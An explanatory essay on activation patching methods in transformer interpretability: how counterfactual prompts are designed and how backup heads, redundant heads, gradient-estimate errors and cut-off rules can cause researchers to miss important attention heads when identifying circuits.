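In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) used separate counterfactuals to work out an entire circuit. A docstring is text that describes a Python function, often listing its arguments in order. If a function takes "load, size, files" and the docstring has already described "load" and "size", the next name should be "files". The small model they studied predicted the right name about 75% of the time.

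The model could find the answer by looking up which name follows "size" in the definition, counting the lines of the docstring, or excluding names that have already appeared twice. Heimersheim and Janiak wanted to study only the first method, so they added arguments to the definition that made the other two give wrong answers. Accuracy fell to 56%. They then made three counterfactuals by replacing names with random words, and noised every head at every position, using 50 prompts.

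| Names replaced | Main heads with an effect | Where they write |
|---|---|---|
| "files" in the definition | 3.0, 3.6 | the final position |
| "load" and "size" in the definition | 1.4 | the comma after "size" |
| | 2.0 | "files" in the definition |
| | 3.0, 3.6 | the final position |
| "load" and "size" in the docstring | 1.4 | the final position |

Heads 3.0 and 3.6 respond when the answer changes, and they attend to it about twice as much as to the other arguments, so they probably copy it into the prediction. Heads 1.4 and 2.0 don't stand out in that test, so they are unlikely to carry the answer. They do matter when "size" changes in the definition, because they pass that name from "size" to the comma and then to "files". Head 1.4 also brings "size" from the docstring to the final position. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 can then attend to the argument marked as following "size".

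Head 1.4 therefore has two functions. A counterfactual that changed all the names at once would have shown that the head matters at both positions, but not that one effect depends on the definition and the other on the docstring. Heimersheim and Janiak later found that the head's behaviour depends on the token it writes to. At a comma it attends to the last few tokens, while at the word "param", which introduces each argument in the docstring, it attends to what followed an earlier "param".

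Head 0.5 shows effects in most of the sweeps. Patching it changes the logit difference by up to 1.1, but forcing it to attend only to the current token lowers the difference by less than 0.1. The head mostly re-encodes the current token, so almost any change to a relevant word affects its output. An effect under many counterfactuals may therefore mean that a head does something general.

To test the circuit, Heimersheim and Janiak kept eight heads and replaced the outputs of all the others. The model then chose the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% by chance. Adding heads 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 to the circuit raised its accuracy to 58%. They had earlier seen a small effect from head 2.3 but judged the head inessential because it attended to all the arguments without distinguishing the right one. The separate counterfactuals explained the main steps convincingly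 but were less reliable for ruling out the remaining heads.

### Narrow changes for exploring, wide changes for confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when looking for the heads involved in a behaviour, because an effect then indicates what the head tracks.

Small changes also make the results easier to interpret. Noising tends to be too sensitive because a large change can disrupt any head that reads any part of it. A small change disrupts fewer heads. Denoising tends not to be sensitive enough because, after a large change, restoring one head often can't recover the answer while other necessary information is still missing. A small change leaves most of that information intact, so restoring one head is more likely to help.

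The recommended way to confirm a circuit is to use a wide set of counterfactuals that varies every property the circuit is supposed to use. The researcher noises everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. If a property stays fixed, the excluded heads can still carry it to the output, which can make an incomplete circuit look complete.

Suppose a researcher has wrongly excluded the duplicate-token and induction heads from the indirect object circuit. With the counterfactual "Alice and Bob … Alice", the repeated name first appears in the same position as in the clean prompt, so the excluded heads still supply that position and the circuit passes the test. With "Alice and Bob … Charlie", no name repeats, so the excluded heads can't supply that position and the circuit should do much worse.

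### Facts, rules and demonstrations in a reasoning trace

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) used the same approach on a longer task in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*. They studied four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters as the models solved logic puzzles step by step. Each puzzle lists facts such as "V is true" and rules such as "If V then F". At each step, the model selects a known fact as a premise, determines whether the step needs another, and then selects a rule.

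| What the counterfactual changes | Decision it should affect |
|---|---|
| A fact used in the solution | which premise to choose |
| Two rules, so that one premise is no longer enough | whether to stop choosing premises |
| The condition of a rule used in the solution | which rule to choose |
| The search order used in the worked examples | which premise to choose |

The last change is to how the model explores possible deductions. The worked examples in the prompt might follow one chain of rules to its end, or try all the available premises before going deeper. The puzzle's facts and rules stay the same, so a head that only reads them should show no effect.

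Nguyen and colleagues used denoising and patched each head at two places. An effect at the changed text suggests that the head reads the information there, while an effect at the token just before the decision suggests that it helps make the choice. Comparing the two effects distinguishes heads that read a rule from heads that select one, even though both respond to the same counterfactual.

Reading heads were mostly in earlier layers than deciding heads. The choice of rule depended on few heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, restoring a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. Three other heads in that model, 10.1, 10.2 and 11.12, were among the main readers of facts, rules and rule conditions. If Nguyen and colleagues had changed only facts, they might have described these as fact-reading heads and missed their broader role.

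Nguyen and colleagues labelled only the five highest-scoring heads for each role, so a head without a given label may still play a part in that role. They also zeroed the selected heads, about 3% of all heads, which reduced the accuracy of reasoning steps to almost zero. Zeroing the same share at random did far less damage. This shows that the selected heads matter as a group, but testing the labels would require showing, for instance, that removing the rule-selecting heads mainly damages the choice of rules.

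Several counterfactuals can also fail to single out any head. The letter-counting study *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* used counterfactuals that changed the word, the letter or both. No attention head in Qwen2.5-3B had a strong and consistent restoring effect when averaged over 1,000 samples. The paper concludes that the information is spread across many heads. If so, it would be a mistake to rule out each head because its individual effect is small.

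### Keeping the rule and changing the words

The designs so far change one property and keep the rest. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, also kept one property and changed the rest. In the task, the model sees examples of a pattern made of arbitrary words and then has to complete a new pair of words with the same pattern. In the ABA pattern the third word repeats the first, as in "cup tree cup", and in the ABB pattern it repeats the second.

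Wessel used two kinds of matched pair, following earlier work on the same circuit. One kind changes the rule but keeps the answer. For example:

| | Example in the prompt | Words to complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt (ABA) | cup tree cup | lamp fish | lamp |
| Second prompt (ABB) | tree cup cup | fish lamp | lamp |

A head that carries only the answer word has the same information in both prompts, so patching it should have no effect and we can rule it out. But if a head carries the rule, patching its activation from the first prompt into the second should make the model apply ABA to "fish lamp" and answer "fish". This pair should therefore meet the earlier requirement that a patch be able to change the output, even though both prompts have the same answer.

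The other kind of pair keeps the rule and swaps the words to complete, so that the answer changes. Patching should then have an effect at heads that carry the answer word but not at heads that carry only the rule. Wessel patched both kinds of pair at the final position to distinguish two groups of heads that write to the same place. In Gemma 2-2B, head 14.0 had the largest effect for the rule and head 18.6 for the word, whether the prompt contained one example or ten. The groups overlapped in Qwen 3-4B, where head 24.31 was among the top five for both the rule and the word when the prompt contained four or ten examples.

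Heads that respond to a change of rule might still store it in a form tied to particular words. To test this, Wessel took the rule-carrying heads' activations from a prompt with ten examples and patched them into a prompt with only one. In the matched condition, the two prompts shared words. In the shuffled-token control, they followed the same rule but had no words in common. These are the accuracies for the ABA rule, over 200 prompts each:

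| Model | No patch | Shared words | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

In Llama, the patch helped just as much when all the words were different, so the improvement can't depend on particular words. In Gemma, 69% of the improvement remained in the control, and in Qwen only 52% did. Wessel concludes that the heads in these two models carry information about the specific words as well as the rule. With 200 prompts, each accuracy is uncertain by several percentage points, so the words could still make a small contribution in Llama.

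For comparison, patching random heads outside the circuit changed accuracy to 66.5% in Llama, 9.0% in Gemma and 30.0% in Qwen. Most of the improvement is therefore specific to the selected heads. The evidence for this is weakest in Llama, which already did fairly well without a patch.

### Designing a pair so that each hypothesis predicts a different answer

A single pair can sometimes distinguish several hypotheses if each predicts a different output. *MIB* does this with multiple-choice questions. Suppose the correct answer to the original question is the fourth option, D, and the correct answer to the counterfactual question, which uses different letters, is the second option, Q. The model should choose B, the original question's second option, if the patched activation carries the answer's position, and Q if it carries the letter. Changing only the position or only the letters would make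 some of these hypotheses harder to distinguish.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) applied the idea to how models retrieve one item from a list of linked items. A model might find the item by its place in the list, by the word linked to it, or by a pointer to the item itself. Its prompt pairs make each method produce a different answer after patching, and all three differ from the original answer. However, the answer produced by the pointer method is also the one the model would give to the counterfactual prompt, so the patch may have moved either a pointer or the finished answer.

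A follow-up, *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), applies the test to many samples and counts how often each prediction is correct. It also counts patches with no effect and outputs that none of the three methods predicts. The list has 20 items, so many such outputs are possible. A researcher who measured only the logit difference between two chosen answers could miss them and might think the patch had done little.

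### Properties that no counterfactual varied

These designs test only the properties that the researcher thought to vary. Heimersheim and Janiak considered heads 0.2 and 0.4 essential to the docstring circuit, but their three main tests didn't show that either head was essential. Head 0.2 appears to help head 1.4 find the argument after "param", and all three counterfactuals left "param" in place. Heimersheim and Janiak found head 0.2 only after they replaced that word and inspected the attention patterns, and they were less confident about its role. Head 0.4 helps the model distinguish a later docstring line from an earlier one, which doesn't depend on the argument names. They identified its role by swapping its attention patterns between positions.

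Even a replacement word can introduce a property the researcher overlooked. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers recalled being confused by the result of replacing "param" with "arg". They had assumed the words were equivalent, but head 0.2 treats "param" specially.

Some properties can't vary independently within a template. In a sentence with only two candidate names, if the repeated name comes first, the answer must come second. Heimersheim and Nanda describe their counterfactuals in terms of the answer's position, while Wang and colleagues describe the steering heads in terms of the repeated name's position. Rearranging the two names can't distinguish these descriptions. A sentence that introduced three people could, because the answer could then move while the repeated name stayed in place.

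Wessel similarly acknowledges that pairs contrasting ABA with ABB find heads that distinguish the two rules, but may miss early heads that support both. In Gemma, patching all the identified heads from a prompt with ten examples raised accuracy on one-example ABA prompts to 88%, while the model reached 99% with all ten examples in its prompt. Wessel thinks the missing heads probably explain the difference. Finding them would require a counterfactual that removes the pattern altogether, such as three unrelated words in each example.

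## When a head with no measured effect still matters

A counterfactual can change the right property and still leave an important head with no measured effect. Another head may supply the same information, later heads may make up for the loss, or effects of opposite sign may cancel. Researchers who estimate patching effects from gradients can also miss heads that exact patching would reveal. Adding more prompts of the same kind rarely helps, because these errors are systematic.

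### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose heads A and B each write 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. A later component reads both outputs, a and b, and adds up to 4 to the logit difference. It could combine them in several ways:

AND: 4 · max(0, a + b − 1)

OR: 4 · min(1, a + b)

Sum: 2 · (a + b)

All of these give 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, so the two unpatched runs can't distinguish them, but patching one head at a time can. The effects below are fractions of the difference of 4 between the two runs.

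| Combination | Logit difference after noising one head | Effect of noising | Logit difference after denoising one head | Effect of denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |

In an AND relationship, the later component needs both heads, as in the "Nobel Peace" example, so noising either head has an effect but denoising only one does not. In an OR relationship, either head is enough, so noising one changes nothing while the other is still clean. A researcher who ran only a noising sweep, one head at a time, would rule out both, even though noising them together would reduce the logit difference from 4 to 0.

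*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most automated searches for circuits rely on noising. A greedy search, which leaves each component noised if the output doesn't change, keeps only one head of an OR pair. If it noises A first, the output doesn't change, so it drops A. Noising B then brings the output to 0, so it keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. A search that uses gradient estimates drops both heads, because the OR function is flat where a + b = 2 and the gradient is therefore zero for both.

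The counterfactual theory of causation has long faced this difficulty. In a standard example that Mueller retells, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If we remove one rock at a time, the other still breaks the bottle, so by this test, neither rock caused the damage. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller thinks it is rare in everyday life but likely in neural networks, where many components write in parallel and researchers can often prune a good share of them without much loss.

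A narrow dataset can make the problem worse. Mueller imagines one component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts country names. On prompts that always contain both kinds of term, the two detectors look interchangeable. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts that differ over the whole training data can be redundant on one small task.

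In 2024, Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components usually add their effects, as in the last row of the table, so each one has an effect that can be measured. Chen and colleagues have since found some evidence of overdetermination in GPT-2 small. They ran noising and denoising searches that kept equal numbers of connections, then labelled connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as sums. On the indirect object task, removing a single OR connection barely changed the output. The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while AND connections typically came from heads with different functions.

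This pattern fits interchangeable heads, but it doesn't prove that both supply the information at once. If later heads compensated for a lost connection, noising would miss that connection too. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some connections whose effects just add together will be mislabeled as AND.

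The practical remedy is to run both the noising and denoising sweeps and exclude a head only if it shows no effect in either. This roughly doubles the compute. Testing every pair jointly would take 10,296 patches per prompt pair in GPT-2 small, and testing every set of three would take 487,344. It makes more sense to find candidate heads by denoising and then noise them together. Rerunning a greedy search in a different order also helps, because heads that replace one another from run to run are probably alternatives. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect object task, Chen and colleagues found that greedy searches with different random seeds disagreed on about 22 more connections when using noising alone than when using both methods.

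### Effects that stop partway along a chain

Counterfactual dependence isn't always transitive, so A can affect B and B can affect the output without A affecting the output. Mueller gives an example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder.

Suppose head A raises head B's output from 6 to 8 on the clean prompt, and later layers respond only to whether B's output is above 5. Noising A lowers B's output to 6, which doesn't affect later layers. Noising B lowers its output to 0 and changes the answer. A sweep scored by the logit difference therefore keeps B and drops A, so the researcher can't explain where part of B's output comes from.

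Mueller cites conditions under which dependence does carry along the chain. One sufficient pair is that A can put B into every state B can take, and that every route from A to the output passes through B. Single heads rarely meet either condition, because many components contribute to B's input and the residual stream provides routes around B. Mueller therefore recommends treating each connection in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it joins.

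Mueller studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. Earlier work had traced the behaviour to sparse features, which are patterns that a separately trained network extracts from the model's activations. One important attention feature in layer 3 promoted the next item in a sequence, but the circuit included nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the logit difference, and found features for particular numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing sequences in layer 2.

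Whether it was a mistake to leave these parts out depends on the purpose. A researcher pruning the model can ignore parts that don't change its output, but one predicting its behaviour on new inputs probably needs at least some of them. Keeping every local dependency would soon make the circuit unreadable. Mueller's search also found features that respond inside citations, which may reflect the dataset more than counting. A researcher can recover a head like A by patching it and recording the change in B's output or attention pattern rather than in the logits.

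### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues met a different problem in 2022. After finding the three copying heads, which they call name movers, they knocked out all three at once to check for other heads with the same role. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

After the knockout, other heads had large direct effects on the logits, and the eight strongest became the circuit's backup heads. Before the knockout, four of these had behaved much like the original three. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first occurrence of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

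Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. Unlike in the OR case, a backup head contributes little while the main heads are working, so denoising may fail to find it. Denoising inserts the backup head's activation from the clean run, when the main heads were active, so that activation may contain little of the answer.

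*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the takeover in 2026. On its prompts, removing the three copying heads lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

Compensation happens in other tasks too. McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in 2023. Heimersheim and Nanda report that team's estimate that later components restore about 70% of a lost contribution, and argue that the remaining 30% usually leaves the main component visible. This is less true of weak heads than of strong ones. For example, if a head contributes 0.4 to the logit difference and the gap between the clean and counterfactual runs is 7.0, its effect would be 0.057 without compensation. With 70% compensation it is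 0.017, which falls below a cut-off of 0.02. The 70% figure comes from removing whole attention layers, so it may not hold for single heads.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary training text. If nothing compensates for an ablated head, the logit should fall by the head's direct effect, and a smaller fall indicates self-repair. For each head, the study averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it still left a small, noticeable change in the logits.

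Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup heads. The model rescales the residual stream before computing the logits, so removing one component's output can change how strongly the others affect them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* held this rescaling fixed and found that the backups' effects still grew about 80% as much, so most of the takeover in this circuit comes from a change in what the backups do.

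A researcher can recover the main heads by freezing all later heads while patching, so that nothing can compensate. Wang and colleagues' first sweep did this, which is why the three copying heads stood out. To find the backups, the researcher can remove the main heads first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* scores every other head u by how much its effect grows once a set S of main heads is gone:

growth(u) = effect of ablating u without S − effect of ablating u with S in place

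The effect here is the size of the change in the whole output distribution. The normal effect is subtracted because some heads are important whether or not S is present. Ranking heads by growth identified Wang and colleagues' eight backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking them only by their effect after the removal scored 0.758. Attribution methods, which score each head separately, reached at most 0.665 on the undamaged model. A search for heads that are active together scored 0.93 without removing any, but knocking out the heads it selected matched the effect of knocking out the known backups less closely. The paper also proves that, in the undamaged model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant head, in which case single-head tests cannot distinguish the two.

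As a control, the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. The score fell to 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the copying heads. The researchers also removed the copying heads while holding the eight heads with the highest growth to their normal outputs. The logit difference dropped by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held Wang and colleagues' eight instead and 0.27 for random heads. The original list of backups may be missing some that matter.

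The method needs a set of main heads to start from, and its results were weaker in other tests. In 12 further tests on various kinds of head, growth agreed with the freezing test in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads completed circuits better than adding random ones, but better than adding each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. For now, the method is a good way to find candidates, which researchers should then freeze individually to check that each carries the repair.

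### Opposite effects at different positions

As described earlier, averaging signed effects over prompts can hide a head that helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Effects can also cancel within a single prompt. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.0 through what it writes at one token and lowers it by 0.9 through what it writes at another. If the researcher sums the scores over positions, the head's total score is 0.1.

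Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how often this matters for connections in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used gradient estimates to rank the connections twice, once summing signed scores over positions before taking the absolute value and once taking absolute values before summing.

| Connections compared | Share that differs between rankings | Share that differs between data samples |
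|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

The last column shows a control that applies the same ranking method to different samples of the data. About one in six of the top connections changes depending on how the researcher adds up the scores, far more than sampling would explain.

Even when absolute scores are summed across positions, a connection that matters a lot at one token can rank below one with small effects at every token. Haklay and colleagues ranked connections by total absolute score and by the largest score at any position, and 17.5% of the top 1% differed. A fixed limit on circuit size could therefore exclude a head that is essential at only one token.

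To fix this, they score each connection separately at each position, including connections that cross positions. A head at one token uses the query at its own token and reads from earlier tokens through their keys and values. For each of these inputs, the method replaces the clean vector with the counterfactual one, recomputes the head's output and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. The resulting circuit can include a connection at the second "John" and leave it out everywhere else. On the greater-than task, such circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary ones and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

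### Aligning prompts of different lengths

Scores for separate positions are easy to average only if the prompts line up token by token. For more varied text, Haklay and colleagues use a dataset schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans that always come in the same order. The subject span can be one word, such as "war" in a sentence about how long a war lasted, or two, such as "Black Plague" in another prompt. The method adds up the scores of all connections between two spans and averages the totals over prompts.

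Writing a schema by hand requires knowledge of both the task and the model, so the researchers automated the work with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It proposed three schemas from different samples of the data and merged them, then assigned the tokens of each prompt to spans. They accepted a run if at least 90% of prompts had every token in exactly one span and the spans in the right order, and discarded the prompts that failed. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B didn't meet their standards for this step.

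The choice of spans affects how closely a circuit matches the model. On the greater-than task, the schema written from the text alone put all four digits of the starting year into one span, although the model mainly needs the last two. Small circuits built with this schema matched the model less well. When the researchers also marked which tokens most influenced the model's output, Claude split the year into two pairs of digits, as a human had done. Across the tasks, circuits from schemas made with this extra information were about as faithful as those from human schemas, and sometimes more faithful.

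Every prompt must have the same spans in the same order, which still excludes a lot of natural text. Labels can also be valid but wrong, and the method can't remove those automatically. Cancellation can also return, because the formula adds signed scores within a span and averages signed totals over prompts. If a head has opposite effects on the two words of "Black Plague", its score for that span can be near zero. Researchers can catch such cases by checking a head's largest absolute effect at any single token, as well as its average, before ruling it out.

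### Heads that a gradient estimate misses

Kramár and colleagues corrected two weaknesses of the gradient estimate described earlier, and they call the result AtP\*.

One weakness of gradient estimates is that they can be far too small when attention is saturated. Suppose a head's attention to a name depends on a single match score z through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which is what softmax reduces to when only one key's score changes. On the clean prompt z is 6, so the attention is 0.998, and on the counterfactual z is −2, so the attention is 0.119. Patching the query lowers the attention by 0.878. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the drop is only 8 × 0.0025, or 0.02, which is more than 40 times too small.

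AtP\* corrects this by recomputing the attention pattern with the counterfactual query or key, and using the gradient only for what happens afterwards:

change ≈ (attention after the patch − clean attention) · gradient with respect to the attention

Applying the correction to all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. In tests on Pythia-12B with a prompt about cities and countries, the correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components.

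The other weakness appears when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. A small error in estimating either effect can then bring the estimated total close to zero. Kramár and colleagues found a badly underestimated neuron whose direct effect was 12.2 times its total effect. If the total is 1, the direct effect is 12.2 and the indirect effect is −11.2. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 9% brings the estimated total to about zero, although the true effect may be among the largest in the model.

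To prevent this near-cancellation, AtP\* recalculates the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averages the absolute values. If the neuron's whole indirect effect runs through one later layer, blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 12.2, which the other estimates can't cancel because the average uses absolute values. In a 12-layer model, the correction would raise the final score from about 0 to about 1.1. The correction requires one backward pass per layer, and its benefit shrinks on larger datasets because the near-cancellation tends to occur only on particular prompt pairs.

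Even with both corrections, AtP\* can miss components, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical check. They set aside the highest-ranked components, which they can patch exactly, and then patch random subsets of all components. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. The difference estimates what the component does alone. They then find the smallest effect size θ for which they can reject, at a chosen confidence level, the hypothesis that any remaining component has an effect of θ or more. This lets them say, for example, "with 99% confidence, no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect above θ", and taking more samples lowers θ.

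This check assumes that effects roughly add up, which OR pairs violate. Suppose each subset includes any given component with probability 1%. A subset with head A then shows the OR pair's full effect of 4 only if it also includes B, so A's estimated effect is 0.04. The bound limits how large a missed single-head effect could be, but it barely constrains the effects of heads that matter only in combination.

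AtP\* is also designed to reproduce the results of exact patching, including its mistakes. A version of AtP\* got the 0.665 score for finding backup heads, the best of the attribution methods tested on the undamaged model. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, patching all 144 heads exactly takes little compute, so there is little reason to accept any of these risks for whole heads. In larger models, a researcher can recompute attention to recover missed heads, patch the doubtful cases exactly, and report the bound for the rest.

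### When patching and ablation disagree

A researcher might rule out a head because ablating it does nothing, although patching it would have changed the answer. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the two tests measure different quantities. The theorem covers a simplified model in which each component adds an amount α(x) along a fixed direction. The score s is a weighted sum of these amounts plus a constant, and its sign decides between two answers. For a component with weight β:

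patching changes s by β · (α(x′) − α(x))

ablation changes s by −β · α(x)

The effect of patching a head depends on the difference between its outputs on the two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends only on its output on the clean prompt. A head can therefore have a small patching effect and a large ablation effect, or the reverse.

Khemais then constructs a case in which every single patch flips the answer and no single ablation does. With two heads, weights of 1 and no constant, let each head output −0.5 on the clean prompt and 1 on the counterfactual:

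| Intervention on the clean prompt | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | original |
| Patch one head | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | flipped |
| Ablate one head | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | original |

The construction works for any larger number of heads if the constant keeps the clean score at −1. It doesn't require any backup head to become active when another head is ablated, so a large patching effect alongside a weak ablation effect is not enough to show self-repair.

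The example is less of a problem if the researcher measures the logit difference instead of counting flipped answers, because ablating one head then has a clear effect, halving the score from −1 to −0.5. The formulas also allow a worse case, in which a head outputs 0 on the clean prompt and 2 on the counterfactual. Ablating this head changes nothing, while patching it moves the score by 2. Such a head might signal that a name has occurred three times, and its output of 0 on other prompts would help the model reach the right answer. The opposite case is the constant signal discussed earlier, which shows up under ablation but not under patching.

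Khemais also trained small transformers on an artificial lookup task. In one of them, patching a single MLP layer flipped the answer on 85% of pairs, but ablating the direction in its weights that carried the difference left 57% of answers correct. The two tests only partly disagree, since the ablation still caused errors on 43% of inputs. The component was also an MLP layer rather than a head.

The simplified model assumes that removing one component leaves the others' outputs unchanged, which is false whenever later components respond to the removal. Across 39 ablations in five networks, its predictions got worse as this interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cut-off that seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations failed on the other 25. The two formulas are exact within the simplified model, but researchers can't use them to predict how far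 the tests will diverge in a particular language model.

If a study excluded a head only because ablating it had little effect, it still needs to patch the head from a matched counterfactual and measure the change on a continuous scale. If the patch has a clear effect, the head can transmit the property that the counterfactual changes. Ablating the head together with others that respond to the same patch will then show whether the clean answer depends on them as a group.

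## Setting a threshold and testing all excluded heads together

A head that can respond to the changed property almost never shows an effect of exactly zero, so researchers have to decide how small an effect must be before they rule the head out. They decide this for each head separately, but the resulting claim is about all the excluded heads together. Many small effects can add up to a large one, and two heads may each show little effect alone because each compensates when the other is replaced. After choosing a cut-off, researchers need to replace the outputs of all the excluded heads in a single run and check whether the model still shows the behaviour.

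### Choosing a cut-off

Some rules compare a head with the other heads, such as Zhang and Nanda's cut-off of two standard deviations from the mean. This cut-off depends on how many strong heads there are. Suppose one of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has an effect of 1, another has 0.5 and the rest have none. The cut-off is then about 0.20, and the head with 0.5 stays in. If ten heads instead of one have an effect of 1, the cut-off rises to about 0.59 and the head with 0.5 drops out.

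The rule can also detect at most 36 heads, because by Chebyshev's inequality at most a quarter of any set of numbers lie two or more standard deviations from their mean. If a behaviour depended equally on half the heads, the rule would detect none of them.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the study of a particle-jet classifier, also uses a threshold of two standard deviations, but it measures the spread between five copies of the model trained from different random starting points. This threshold tests whether a head's effect is distinguishable from zero, not whether the head stands out. Twelve of the model's 16 heads pass, but the circuit includes only the top six, leaving out six heads that have a clear effect when zeroed.

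Other rules fix the threshold in advance. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes how ACDC, an automated search from 2023, works back from the output and ablates each connection in turn. ACDC leaves a connection ablated if doing so raises the KL divergence by less than a set amount. These increases can add up to a large total even when the threshold is small. With a threshold of 0.001, 10,000 removals could in principle raise the divergence by almost 10.

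A third option is to keep a fixed number of components, such as the top eight heads or the top 1% of connections. This makes circuits easy to compare, but the excluded heads can have effects of any size, and the ninth head may be almost as strong as the eighth.

None of these rules accounts for how precisely the researcher has measured the effect. Suppose a head's average normalised effect is 0.01, the effect varies between prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the cut-off is 0.02. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.05. The effect is not significantly different from zero, but it could be well above the cut-off. With 2,500 pairs, the interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.018. The effect is now significant, but the researcher has much better grounds for ruling the head out because the whole interval lies below the cut-off.

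### Repeating the selection on new prompts

Heads near a cut-off can move in or out of a circuit when the researcher draws new prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard reported this in 2025 for EAP-IG, a widely used method that scores connections with gradients. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, followed this up on four models and three tasks. From about 10,000 prompts per task they drew four samples of 1,000, found a circuit of the same target size on each, and measured how far each pair of circuits overlapped:

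overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

If two circuits of 100 connections share 80, the overlap is 80 / 120, or 0.67.

Wu and colleagues trace part of the instability to the scoring formula. EAP-IG moves the input from the counterfactual to the clean prompt in small steps, and multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the way. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step:

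EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) · (g_0 + … + g_(K−1)) / K

CEAP score = Σ g_k · (a_(k+1) − a_k)

Here a_k is the activation after k of K steps, and g_k is the gradient there. Suppose an activation rises steadily from 0 to 4 in the first tenth of the steps and then stays at 4, while the output equals the activation until it reaches 3.9 and then stays at 3.9. The activation contributes 3.9 to the output, and CEAP gives it 3.9 if there are many small steps. EAP-IG gives it only about 0.39, because the output doesn't respond to the activation for most of the steps, which makes the average gradient about 0.1. A researcher using EAP-IG could therefore exclude this connection and keep one that contributes 0.5.

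CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. The comparison used a separate circuit for each template, because circuits also differ between templates.

A study can report how often each head was selected across samples to show which exclusions are unstable and therefore weak. A stable exclusion can still be wrong, because new samples don't correct systematic errors such as missed backup heads.

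### Comparing with random heads

A chosen set of heads can look important because patching almost any heads would change the output. For example, patching the three reader heads that Gupta and colleagues chose restored 17 of 76 answers, but patching three random heads restored 10. Without the random-head result, a reader might conclude that the heads outside the chosen set do nothing.

Gupta and colleagues' other comparisons are clearer. They ranked heads by how many answers each restored alone, then patched the top eight together, mostly on answers they had not used for the ranking. This restored 69% to 92% of answers in three models, while random sets of eight restored at most 8%. In Gemma-2-2b, a chosen set of seven restored 80%, while the best of 30 random sets restored 29%.

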